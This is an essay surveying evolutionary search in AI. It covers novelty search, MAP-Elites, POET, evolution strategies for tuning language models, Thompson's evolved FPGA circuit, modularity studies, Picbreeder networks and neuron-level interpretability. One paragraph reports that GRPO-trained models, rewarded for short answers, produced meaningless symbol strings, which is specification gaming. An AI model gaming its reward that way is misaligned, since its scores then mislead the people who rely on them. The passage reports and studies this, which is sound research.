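Clune expects a search for general AI to fail if it uses an intelligence test as the fitness function, even if people could agree on a test. He borrows an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which a breeder starts with bacteria and keeps the ones that do best on an IQ test. Every bacterium scores zero, so the breeder has no reason to prefer one to another. The test becomes useful only once the candidates are about as intelligent as a child.

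A score can also lead the search away from its goal, which researchers call *deception*. Lehman and Stanley compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the victim tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the victim has to push their fingers further in, which would lower a score for "distance out of the trap". Clune gives the example of the microwave oven, which came out of research on radar. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have produced it.

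Shortening a sorting network is deceptive in the same way. According to *How Composite Novelty Overcomes Deception and Discovers Minimal Sorting Networks*, a search may have to change a network drastically and make it worse before finding a shorter one.

Lehman and Stanley report that specialists disagree about how much deception matters. Some think others exaggerate its importance, while one concluded that only deceptive problems are hard. People can get around deception by setting a series of tasks, each a little harder than the last, but they have to know the intermediate steps in advance. Clune accepts that a direct score can work when the candidates are already close to the goal, and his argument is about searches that start far from it.

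### Rewarding novelty

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, *novelty search*, drops the goal from the score. They tested it on small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. If the score is closeness to the exit, a robot that drives into a dead end beside the exit outscores one that starts down the long route to it. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that selection then removes the second robot.

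Novelty search instead scores each robot by how far it finishes from where others have finished. The score is the average distance from its finishing point to the nearest few finishing points among the other robots and an archive of earlier ones. The first robot to finish in a dead end scores well, but once several have finished there, later ones score poorly, so the search spreads into the rest of the maze. Lehman and Stanley argue that this also pushes behaviour towards complexity, because the number of simple behaviours is limited.

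*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared several methods over 100 runs each in a very deceptive maze. Neither the search that rewarded closeness to the exit nor a random baseline ever solved it. Novelty search solved it in 48 runs. A related method, which rewards robots for departing from a prediction based on earlier generations, solved it in 67.

These mazes were built to defeat a distance score, so the margin is weak evidence about ordinary problems, and Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is no panacea. It also relies on people to decide which differences count. Clune points out that an almost endless number of network settings make a robot fall over at once, and these are not worth collecting. Rewarding the robot for reaching new places in a simulated San Francisco would be more useful, because it would have to learn to climb stairs, open doors and cross streets.

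In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman make the broader claim that people can explore intelligently without an objective, and they extend it well beyond computing. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, by Woolley and Stanley, examines whether setting an objective does hidden harm. The work was motivated partly by results from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures.

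### Archives of champions, and tasks that evolve

A search that rewards only novelty does not favor candidates that perform well. *Quality-diversity* methods also reward performance, but they compare each candidate only with similar ones. In one such method, MAP-Elites, the designer picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible combinations into cells. If the goal is speed, each cell holds the fastest robot found so far in its range of heights and weights. The search copies a robot from some cell, alters the copy, and measures its height, weight and speed. It then puts the new robot in the matching cell unless a robot at least as fast is already there.

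A changed copy of a tall, thin robot may therefore replace the robot in the cell for short, fat ones. Clune calls this *goal switching* and thinks it explains much of these methods' success, because a design that has stopped improving in one cell can be replaced by one that developed in another. He and his colleagues used such an archive to let a damaged robot find a new way to walk within a minute or two.

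The archive still covers only one fixed environment. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Clune also worked on, evolves the tasks together with the agents that attempt them. It starts with one easy obstacle course and one network that controls a walking robot. When the robot does well enough, POET makes a slightly changed copy of the course, perhaps with a wider gap. It tests the existing agents on the new course and discards the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any of them. Otherwise, it copies the agent that did best and trains the copy on the new course, while the original continues on its old one. When an agent was stuck on its course, replacing it with an agent from another course often led to much better performance.

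POET is an attempt at open-ended search, which keeps producing new challenges and solutions without a fixed goal. The first version could only vary hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could never produce a door, a chess game or a sentence, no matter how many generations it ran.

### Clune's three pillars

Clune's AI-generating algorithm would extend this automation to everything that people now design by hand. He thinks the history of machine learning supports the idea. In computer vision, researchers first programmed the whole system. Later they designed only the features, such as edge detectors, and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012, they let networks learn the features too. Clune expects the design of learning systems to be automated in the same way. His plan has three parts, which he calls pillars.

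| Pillar | What the search would learn | What people would still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | The parts of the network and how they connect | The way of writing architectures down, and the computing power |
| Learning algorithms | How the network changes with experience, including how it explores, plans and avoids forgetting | The "materials", such as the kinds of neuron and connection |
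| Learning environments | The tasks, their order and what counts as success in each | The range of worlds the generator can express, and a rule for which ones to keep |

The first pillar had the most evidence behind it when Clune wrote. Automatic searches had already found architectures that beat the best hand-designed networks on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

Work on learning algorithms usually uses two loops. In the inner loop, a network learns a task. In the outer loop, a search adjusts the network or its learning rule so that it learns the next task faster. Clune's group used this approach to address catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old skills as it learns new ones, and trained a network that could learn 600 tasks in sequence. The outer loop is often an evolutionary search. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues,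 2025) cites several studies from 2022 to 2025 that used evolution to learn how to learn. *AGAR* describes EvoX, a 2026 system that evolves the search strategy itself.

Clune considers the third pillar the hardest. Besides POET, his group trained networks to generate training data for other networks. A student network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from this data than from real examples, although people could not recognise anything in the images. But he calls how to score the generator of environments a "wide open question". Until it is answered, the difficulty of scoring intelligence has only moved from the agent to its environment. By 2026 no pillar had replaced the human designers of the leading AI systems.

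### What one score can tell

Evolutionary search gets very little information from each trial. *AGAR* notes that it assigns fitness to a finished candidate, so you can't tell from a low score which part or step was at fault. Gradient descent, by contrast, computes a separate correction for every parameter. The difference is easiest to measure in *evolution strategies*, a family of methods that mutate all the parameters of a network at once.

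In the form that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used, the search makes n altered copies of a network and combines their scores into an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest:

g ≈ (1/(n s)) Σ F(θ + s e<sub>i</sub>) e<sub>i</sub>

Here θ is the list of parameters, e<sub>i</sub> is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, s sets the size of the changes, and F is the score. The formula multiplies each random change by its score and averages the results, so changes with higher scores count for more. The parameters then move a small step in the direction of that average.

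For example, a network might have one parameter x, currently 1, and the score F(x) = −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3. If s is 0.1 and the two random numbers are +1 and −1, chosen for simplicity, the copies have parameters 1.1 and 0.9 and score −3.61 and −4.41. Multiplying each score by its random number and adding the results gives −3.61 + 4.41 = 0.80. Dividing by n s = 0.2 gives 4, which is exactly the slope calculus gives at x = 1.

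Two trials are enough for one parameter. With millions of parameters, each trial tests only one random direction, and most random directions are almost at right angles to the gradient. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated the error in the estimated gradient for a table of parameters with m rows and n columns, when the score is roughly linear nearby and the search tries each of N random directions forwards and backwards. The average squared error is (mn + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in language models, the search would need almost 17 million directions to reduce the error to the size of the gradient.

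Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in deep learning, gets all 17 million of those numbers from one forward and backward pass through the network. Salimans and colleagues estimated that omitting backpropagation, along with a second network that their comparison method needed, cut the computation by a factor of about three. A full gradient therefore takes only a few times as much computation as finding a score.

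Salimans and colleagues also argued that the number of parameters can overstate a problem's difficulty. If an engineer feeds every input into a simple model twice, the model has twice as many parameters but the problem is no harder. Evolution strategies work even when the score has no usable slope, and computers sharing the work need to exchange only their scores, since each can regenerate the others' random numbers. With 1,440 processors, Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari games, their method needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a standard gradient-based method. With about the same amount of computation, it did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

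### Evolution strategies on language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used a population of 30 to tune language models with billions of parameters, though researchers had assumed for years that evolutionary search could not work on models that large. The models had already been trained by gradient descent. They were tuned on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. The paper compared the results with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and gradient descent makes the better ones more likely.

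Evolution strategies beat GRPO on all seven models, raising accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better GRPO setting. A model with 3 billion parameters went from 10.0% to 60.5% with evolution strategies and to 32.5% with GRPO. In a separate test that rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original model. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way nobody intended. The evolved models didn't do this, but a test with one simple reward is weak evidence that they never would.

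Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two smaller models and four sets of problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases, mostly by a few points. On Countdown, using the same model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues got 37.3% with evolution strategies and 14.8% with GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% and 56.4%. The teams' GRPO scores differ much more than their evolution strategies scores, so they may disagree because Qiu's team tuned GRPO poorly, although that team did search for good GRPO settings for each model.

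Abdi and colleagues also found that as evolution strategies continued to tune the model on Countdown, its accuracy on an older test of common sense fell by about 10%, while the GRPO model's stayed steady. The evolved model's parameters had moved about a thousand times as far as the GRPO model's. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that this movement caused the forgetting. They found that a small share of the larger changes produced nearly all the improvement and that most of the movement had very little effect. They attribute the forgetting to training with too few examples, and saw little of it under better settings.

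Ba and colleagues' comparison of GRPO and evolution strategies, which gave both methods equal computation, is probably the most informative. GRPO improved the model's first answer more, but evolution strategies did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one to be right. In one group of tests, GRPO made the model worse at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons, apparently because it concentrates on a few ways of solving a problem and loses others.

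Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL to reduce the computation that large populations require. It replaces each full table of random changes with the product of two short lists. A 4,096 by 4,096 table needs 8,192 random numbers per candidate instead of 16.8 million, and large models train about a hundred times faster. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling error for a table of that size. They then halved the number of trials per direction, and their version performed significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none.

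Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to tune a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, raising its score on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, from 7% to 33%. They also trained a small language model from scratch with a population of 1,048,576. It predicted text slightly better than a comparable model trained by gradient descent with the same batch size (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). But its training took about 180 times as many hours of computing, roughly as expected when each trial returns a single number.

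Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that a population of 30 altered copies can improve a model with billions of parameters even while every copy scores worse than the model it came from, which happened for long stretches of training. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on a few copies being better than the original, which Salimans and colleagues had called crucial.

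Their explanation is that any large random change does damage, but about the same amount in every direction, so the differences between the scores still show which directions are better. In their simplified model, averaging more copies leaves the step along the gradient the same size, while the random sideways movement shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. With their settings, the sideways movement in the final step is about an eleventh of that in a single copy. Damage from sideways movement grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the final step does less than a hundredth as much. When they used only the change from the best of the 30 copies, scaled down to the same length, the model improved more slowly.

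Hillis's procedure breeds from the best candidates, so it would have failed here, with each generation worse than the last. Evolution strategies succeed by treating the population as a set of measurements, which brings them close to gradient descent. This depends on averaging the candidates, which a computer can do with numerical parameters but not with programs or circuits, so a search over programs or circuits still has to come across a variant that works better.

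## Why evolved systems lack readable parts

A search over circuits or programs keeps the variants that score well, whether or not anyone can follow how they work. Flint argues that this will nearly always produce something tangled. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the possible artifacts that would do a given job are tangled.
2. Search scores artifacts on how well they do the job, and not on how clear they are.
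3. So search ends with a tangled artifact, unless something pushes it towards a clear one.

To support the first premise, Flint imagines going through every text file that contains a valid Python program. Nearly all of them are spaghetti code, and it would take a very long time to reach one that a software company would accept. His example includes programs that do nothing useful, but nearly all programs that work are messy too. A clear program of 20 lines has 21 places to put an extra line. If each place holds either nothing or one of 100 harmless lines, such as one that sets a variable the program never uses, there are 101<sup>21</sup>, or about 10<sup>42</sup>, programs that give the same output, and nearly all of them are cluttered. A programmer could remove this clutter, and nobody has counted the programs whose working parts are tangled together, but there are usually many more ways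 to connect parts than to keep them apart.

Anyone can check the second premise by reading the fitness function, and it holds for nearly all fitness functions. Whether anything else pushes the search towards clear artifacts is an empirical question. If search picked a working artifact at random, counting the clear and unclear ones would answer it. But each candidate is a small change to an earlier one, so the result also depends on where the search starts, which changes it can make and what conditions the candidates face. Flint expects the steps to lead away from clarity even if the search starts from a clear design, but he reports no experiment that tests this.

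Animals are at least a partial counterexample, since they have bones for support, muscles that pull on the bones, and a tube that food passes through. One reader of Flint's essay said he would have expected nothing inside animals to make sense if he had known only that they consist of trillions of tiny machines produced by a search. Another reader replied that animals are understandable only down to the level of organs, and that anyone who tries to apply this understanding in medicine soon runs into things nobody understands. Flint suggests that natural selection somewhat favours separable parts because a genome can hold only limited information.

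### Thompson's circuit

The best-known example of a baffling evolved system is the circuit described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). Thompson evolved it on a Xilinx field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of 64 by 64 small cells. Software can set what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes signals from, so one chip can become many different circuits. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits specified the settings for all 100 cells.

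The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz. Its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

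The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. The bigger the difference between the averages for the two tones, the higher the score. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and crossover and mutation produced the other 49. Earlier experiments had scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold. They failed, probably because small improvements did not raise the score.

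None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, the best circuit was producing waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100, it had no visible errors. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 and tested the circuit again, undoing the change if performance dropped. Only 32 cells affected performance. Surprisingly, a few cells mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Fixing most of these caused only small errors, but fixing one did severe damage, even though no other cell received what it computed (other signals did pass through it). Thompson suggested that these cells affected their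 neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The chip's makers meant each cell to work as a logic gate, whose output is either on or off. That description is accurate only if engineers follow certain rules, such as giving signals time to settle. Thompson points out that human designers need such limits because they can't work out the physics of every piece of metal and silicon at once. They break a system into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another. The evolutionary search tested real chips, so it didn't require these limits and used whatever the transistors happened to do. In Flint's terms, the evolved circuit did not respect the abstraction layer that the chip's designers had built.

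### Moving the circuit

Thompson moved the final population to a different region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its performance, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. The search restored perfect performance after another 100 generations in that region. The original circuit also did worse on other chips of the same model. The circuit worked across the range of about 10°C the chip had experienced during the run. At 43°C, or at 23.5°C with the laboratory windows open, the output flickered briefly to the wrong value for one of the tones.

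A later experiment had worse results. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit to produce regular pulses and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third pulsed at about 30 kHz, far from the original frequency. A simple oscillator that the researchers had built by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of one another. However, they tested only one evolved circuit this way, and its frequency was unsteady even on the chip where it had evolved.

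Thompson thought the remedy was to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to give higher scores to circuits that worked on all of them. So a circuit's robustness depends on the conditions in which the search tests it. By the same reasoning, a search that never tests for clarity does not select for it.

Jurvetson gives a more dramatic account in the comments under his blog post, without naming the experiment. He says that several circuits evolved on Xilinx chips, each in its own "digital sandbox", and that the best one stopped working when the researchers took it out of the room to demonstrate it. According to him, they then discovered that it was using radio-frequency coupling to borrow computing resources from neighbouring cells. If he means Thompson's circuit, as seems likely, he has several details wrong. The candidates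 took turns on the same corner of one chip. The paper mentions no failed demonstration, and the circuit lost a little performance when moved but kept working. Electromagnetic coupling was only one possible explanation, and the unconnected cells were inside the area the search could use.

The circuit is also better understood than its reputation suggests. Researchers later probed it while it ran, simulated it and built a copy from separate chips, and found they could divide it into three parts. When a pulse of the input wave ends, one part starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted. The other two turn this oscillation into a steady output, and the researchers understood them well enough to reproduce their behaviour in simulation. The unconnected cells lie beside the paths that carry signals between the parts, and they slightly alter how long those signals take.

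The researchers still could not explain how the circuit, which is completely inactive during a pulse, responds correctly to the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of its end. Perhaps a small electric charge builds up or drains away slowly somewhere in the chip, but neither the simulation nor the copy reproduced the effect. Even without fully understanding the circuit, the researchers could show that it resets itself on every cycle, so it is very unlikely to start malfunctioning after a long period of normal operation.

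### Why irreducibility is the wrong explanation

Jurvetson's explanation for inscrutability gives no reason to expect even this much success. He relies on computational irreducibility, Wolfram's idea that some processes allow no shortcut to their results.

A mechanism can be completely readable even when its behaviour is hard to predict. In Rule 30, a well-known example of Wolfram's that Jurvetson cited in 2010, the colour of each new cell depends on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if exactly one of these two statements is true: the left neighbour is black; the middle cell or the right neighbour (or both) is black. That rule is the whole mechanism. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell produces 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The pattern soon becomes so irregular that there seems to be no way to find row 1,000 without computing the rows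 before it.

An unpredictable search can also produce a readable result. Nobody could have predicted which sorting network Hillis's run would produce, but the best one was a list of 61 comparisons that anyone can write down and check. Once a run is over, its product is a fixed object, and the difficulty of predicting the run doesn't limit how well we can understand it. The run's history can even help. The researchers who analysed the tone circuit went back to its first ancestor that responded to frequency, because that circuit's behaviour was easier to interpret.

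Irreducibility supports Jurvetson's claim that nobody can foresee exactly what evolution will yield, but it can't explain why evolved systems should be harder to read than designed ones. The argument is stronger when applied to the finished system, which might itself carry out an irreducible computation, as a general AI quite possibly would. Someone could then understand every part and still have to run the system to find out exactly what it would do. But this would be equally true of a designed system, just as a programmer who writes Rule 30 by hand has no shortcut to computing row 1,000.

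### When evolution produces modules

A forum post called *Evolution of Modularity* gives examples of separable parts in living things. Subunits of proteins keep working when biologists fuse them to other proteins. Biologists can swap the circuits that bacteria use to sense chemicals, and the bacteria then follow different chemicals. Changing certain genes can give a fly legs where its antennae should be. By contrast, programs and circuits produced by evolutionary search on a computer are usually "a mess". Evolution produced both, so something else must explain the difference.

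In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon tested one explanation by changing the goal during the search. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is on. When this goal stayed fixed, the search found circuits that worked but did not divide into clear parts. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this one and

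(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

These runs produced modular circuits, with one block for each XOR and a small piece that combined their results. The populations also adapted quickly after each switch.

The two goals need the same blocks and differ only in how they combine them. For example, if X is on, Y is off, and Z and W are both on, the first XOR gives "on" and the second gives "off", so the answer is "off" for the first goal and "on" for the second. A modular circuit can switch goals by changing its last piece, whereas a tangled one may need many changes at once. Kashtan and Alon conclude that the switching seems to lead the population to a region where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that the circuits in this region are modular.

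The experimenters chose goals that already had modular structure, so in a sense they supplied the modules. Critics have also doubted that natural environments often alternate between goals that share parts.

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved modular neural networks without changing the goal. The small networks took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether there was an object on both sides. Selection rewarded only correct answers in some runs, and in others it also favoured lower connection costs, because nerve fibres take material and energy from an animal.

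The study measured modularity as Q, the share of connections that stay inside a module minus the share expected by chance. After 25,000 generations, the typical Q was 0.18 when only performance counted and 0.42 when connections were also penalized. In a network split into two equal halves, where chance alone would put about half of the connections inside the halves, these values would mean that about 68% and 92% of connections stayed inside a half.

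The modules also matched the task. With a connection cost, 56% of the runs produced a network that handled the left and right pixels in separate modules, and none did so without the cost. In 39% of the runs, the network had one neuron whose output exactly matched the correct answer for the left side and another whose output did so for the right. Parts like these have short, accurate descriptions, which is what Flint requires. Selection tends to remove a connection between the two sides that adds nothing to performance, because the connection cost counts it against the network. But the cost doesn't directly reward clarity, and a network with few connections could still be obscure.

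### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal structure of two networks that draw the same picture. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, and the other was trained by gradient descent.

A small neural network draws each Picbreeder picture. For every point in the picture, the network takes the position and distance from the centre, and gives the point's hue, saturation and brightness. Each unit inside the network also gives a number for every point, so researchers can draw each unit's output as a picture too. This lets them see everything the network does and how it builds up the result, which isn't possible with a language model. The units use different mathematical functions. For example, a sine wave makes a pattern repeat, and a bell curve makes a pattern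 symmetrical because it gives the same value on both sides of the centre.

Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. The site then made new networks from those that had produced the chosen pictures, using mutation, and also crossover if the visitor had chosen several. The networks began very small, and mutations occasionally added a unit or a connection. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. There was no target picture, so if a picture that looked like an egg turned into one that looked like a teapot, the visitor could start selecting for teapots.

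Kumar and colleagues started with an evolved network that draws a skull on Picbreeder. Gradient descent got stuck on all three attempts to reproduce the picture using the network's original irregular wiring. They therefore rewrote the evolved network in a regular, layered form that performed exactly the same computation. Then they gave the layered network new random weights (the strengths of its connections) and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every point. It learned to draw an identical-looking skull. The evolved solution would also have fitted in this network, so gradient descent could in principle have found that solution.

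The two networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, the left and right sides match from an early layer onwards. Separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network uses only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network is a patchwork of irregular patterns that look little like a skull, and its two sides don't match until the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in different places, such as the two sides of a face, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*.

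Kumar and colleagues then used weight sweeps to test whether the parts were useful. A sweep varies one weight while holding the rest fixed, and redraws the picture at each value. In the evolved skull, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In an evolved apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, sweeping a weight mostly smears or warps the picture and nearly always destroys its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues selected the sweeps that showed each network at its best, but they say these are broadly representative, and they published all the others.

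Looking at one unit at a time misses features spread over several units, so a trained network could look disordered even if it were as well organised as the evolved one. To test this, Kumar and colleagues used a standard statistical method to look for better combinations of units, and also changed many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in sensible ways. The same contrast appeared with a butterfly and an apple, and the disorder persisted when the trained networks used the simpler units common in deep learning.

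Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th steps, well before the picture looked like a skull. Later features built on it, so a change to the face usually affected both sides. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture. It could reduce the error on each side separately, and the score did not reward using the similarity between them.

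### People, pictures and the limits of the comparison

Visitors to Picbreeder may have supplied much of the order. People like symmetry, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, and a visitor who wants a better face will tend to reject networks whose changes break that symmetry. Visitors were therefore indirectly selecting for networks that varied in sensible ways, even though they could not see the wiring. The two procedures also differed in several ways, including the network's starting size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having no target.

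The choice of picture also favours evolution. A small evolved network had already drawn the skull, so a compact solution was known to exist. Gradient descent had to copy the picture with no reward for compactness. Each network also draws only one picture. Training a network on many different skulls, an experiment Kumar and colleagues suggest, might force it to find what the skulls have in common.

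They also suspect that large language models are fractured in the same way. As evidence, they mention that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. Such behaviour is weak evidence about internal structure, because a model can make these mistakes for other reasons, and GPT-4 no longer made this one. Interpretability research can test the suspicion more directly by looking inside the models.

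### Evolution or the fixed score?

An older experiment by Woolley and Stanley helps separate the effects of evolution from those of pursuing a target. They used the same evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder but replaced the visitors with a score for how closely each network's output matched a chosen Picbreeder picture. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. Extra size is only a hint of fracturing, but it suggests that evolution towards a fixed picture has much the same problem as gradient descent.

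| Search | What it rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution of the tone circuit (Thompson) | One fixed task | No modular layout |
| Evolution of logic circuits (Kashtan and Alon) | One fixed task | Tangled |
| Evolution of logic circuits (Kashtan and Alon) | Alternating tasks that share parts | Modular |
| Evolution of eight-pixel networks (Clune, Mouret and Lipson) | One fixed task | Mostly tangled |
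| Evolution of eight-pixel networks (Clune, Mouret and Lipson) | One fixed task and low connection costs | More modular, often with separate left and right parts |
| Evolution of picture networks (Woolley and Stanley) | Matching one fixed picture | Larger than the originals |
| Evolution of picture networks (Picbreeder) | Whatever visitors liked | Clean, reusable parts |
| Gradient descent on picture networks (Kumar and colleagues) | Matching one fixed picture | Fractured and entangled |

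The most likely cause of opacity is a score that rewards only performance on one task, in a search where separable parts bring no other advantage. Evolutionary search and gradient descent both usually work this way. Evolution alone can't be the cause, because it produced both tangled and modular systems in the comparison. A fixed target alone doesn't explain the opacity either. Every tangled result in the table came from a fixed target, but the eight-pixel networks with a connection cost also had one and came out modular.

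These results support Flint's conclusion only if we include its exception, which matters in practice. Changing the tasks or penalizing connections can push a search towards separable parts without anyone defining clarity or inspecting the candidates. But all of these circuits and networks are tiny, and most of their tasks divide cleanly into halves. It is much harder to say what the natural parts of a general AI would be, or whether a search that found them would divide the work in a way that people could describe.

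## Whether trained networks can be taken apart and their parts reused

Language models are also products of search, and they are far larger than the circuits and picture networks that researchers have evolved. If Jurvetson is right, engineers can't divide a language model into parts without serious reverse engineering, and can't move a part into another network unless the two developed together. Researchers have now tried both to divide language models into parts and to move parts between networks.

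### What might count as a part

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of neurons works on each token separately. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the token's list, scaled by that activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 in all.

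Neurons are the obvious candidates for parts, but early results were discouraging. One well-known neuron in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns.

Suppose a network must store three concepts in only two numbers. It can treat the numbers as coordinates of a point in a plane, assign the concepts directions 120° apart, and test for each concept by measuring how far the point lies in its direction. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network gets the right answer by ignoring negative readings. If the first two are present together, their readings are only 0.5 each. The scheme works well when few concepts occur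 at once, but neither number can be interpreted by itself.

Many researchers therefore stopped analysing individual neurons and trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a long learned list. Features are often easier to name than neurons. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rewriting is only approximate, so it leaves some of the original computation unexplained.

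A *circuit* is a small set of neurons or features, with the connections between them, that does a particular job. To test a proposed circuit, researchers freeze everything outside it at its average value and see whether the model can still do the job:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything frozen) / (whole model − everything frozen)

For example, the task might be to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is", with the score measuring how strongly the model prefers "are". If the whole model scores 5, the fully frozen model scores 1 and the circuit alone scores 4.6, the circuit keeps 3.6 of the 4 points between the whole and frozen models, so its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. Researchers also freeze the circuit and leave the rest running. If the circuit is complete, this should lower the score as much as freezing everything.

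On four versions of this grammar task, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored close to perfect on both tests. Neurons did about as well as sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had measured the output of each block, where the contributions of its neurons are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

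### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the same model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their program estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's score changes with that activation. It kept the 257 neurons whose estimated influence was above a fixed threshold. The researchers then picked out 23 whose descriptions, written earlier by a language model, seemed especially meaningful.

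The 23 neurons fell into six groups. One group responds to the word "capital", another to "state" and a third to Dallas. A fourth represents Texas, which doesn't appear in the question. The fifth pushes the model towards naming a capital, and the sixth towards outputting "Austin". The model therefore seems to identify the state first and then its capital.

To check this, the researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and observed how the model's answer changed. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing five of the six groups affected the answer as their descriptions suggested, but changing the "state" group did not change the top answer. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of a set of 50 such questions.

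This partitions a trained network into parts, and interventions confirm most of the partition. It is incomplete, because the researchers chose 23 neurons by hand and left out the other 234. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Jurvetson was right that this takes reverse engineering, though software now does much of it.

### How many jobs a neuron has

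In 2023, studies still suggested that most neurons couldn't be interpreted. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls both results in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field gave up on neurons too soon.

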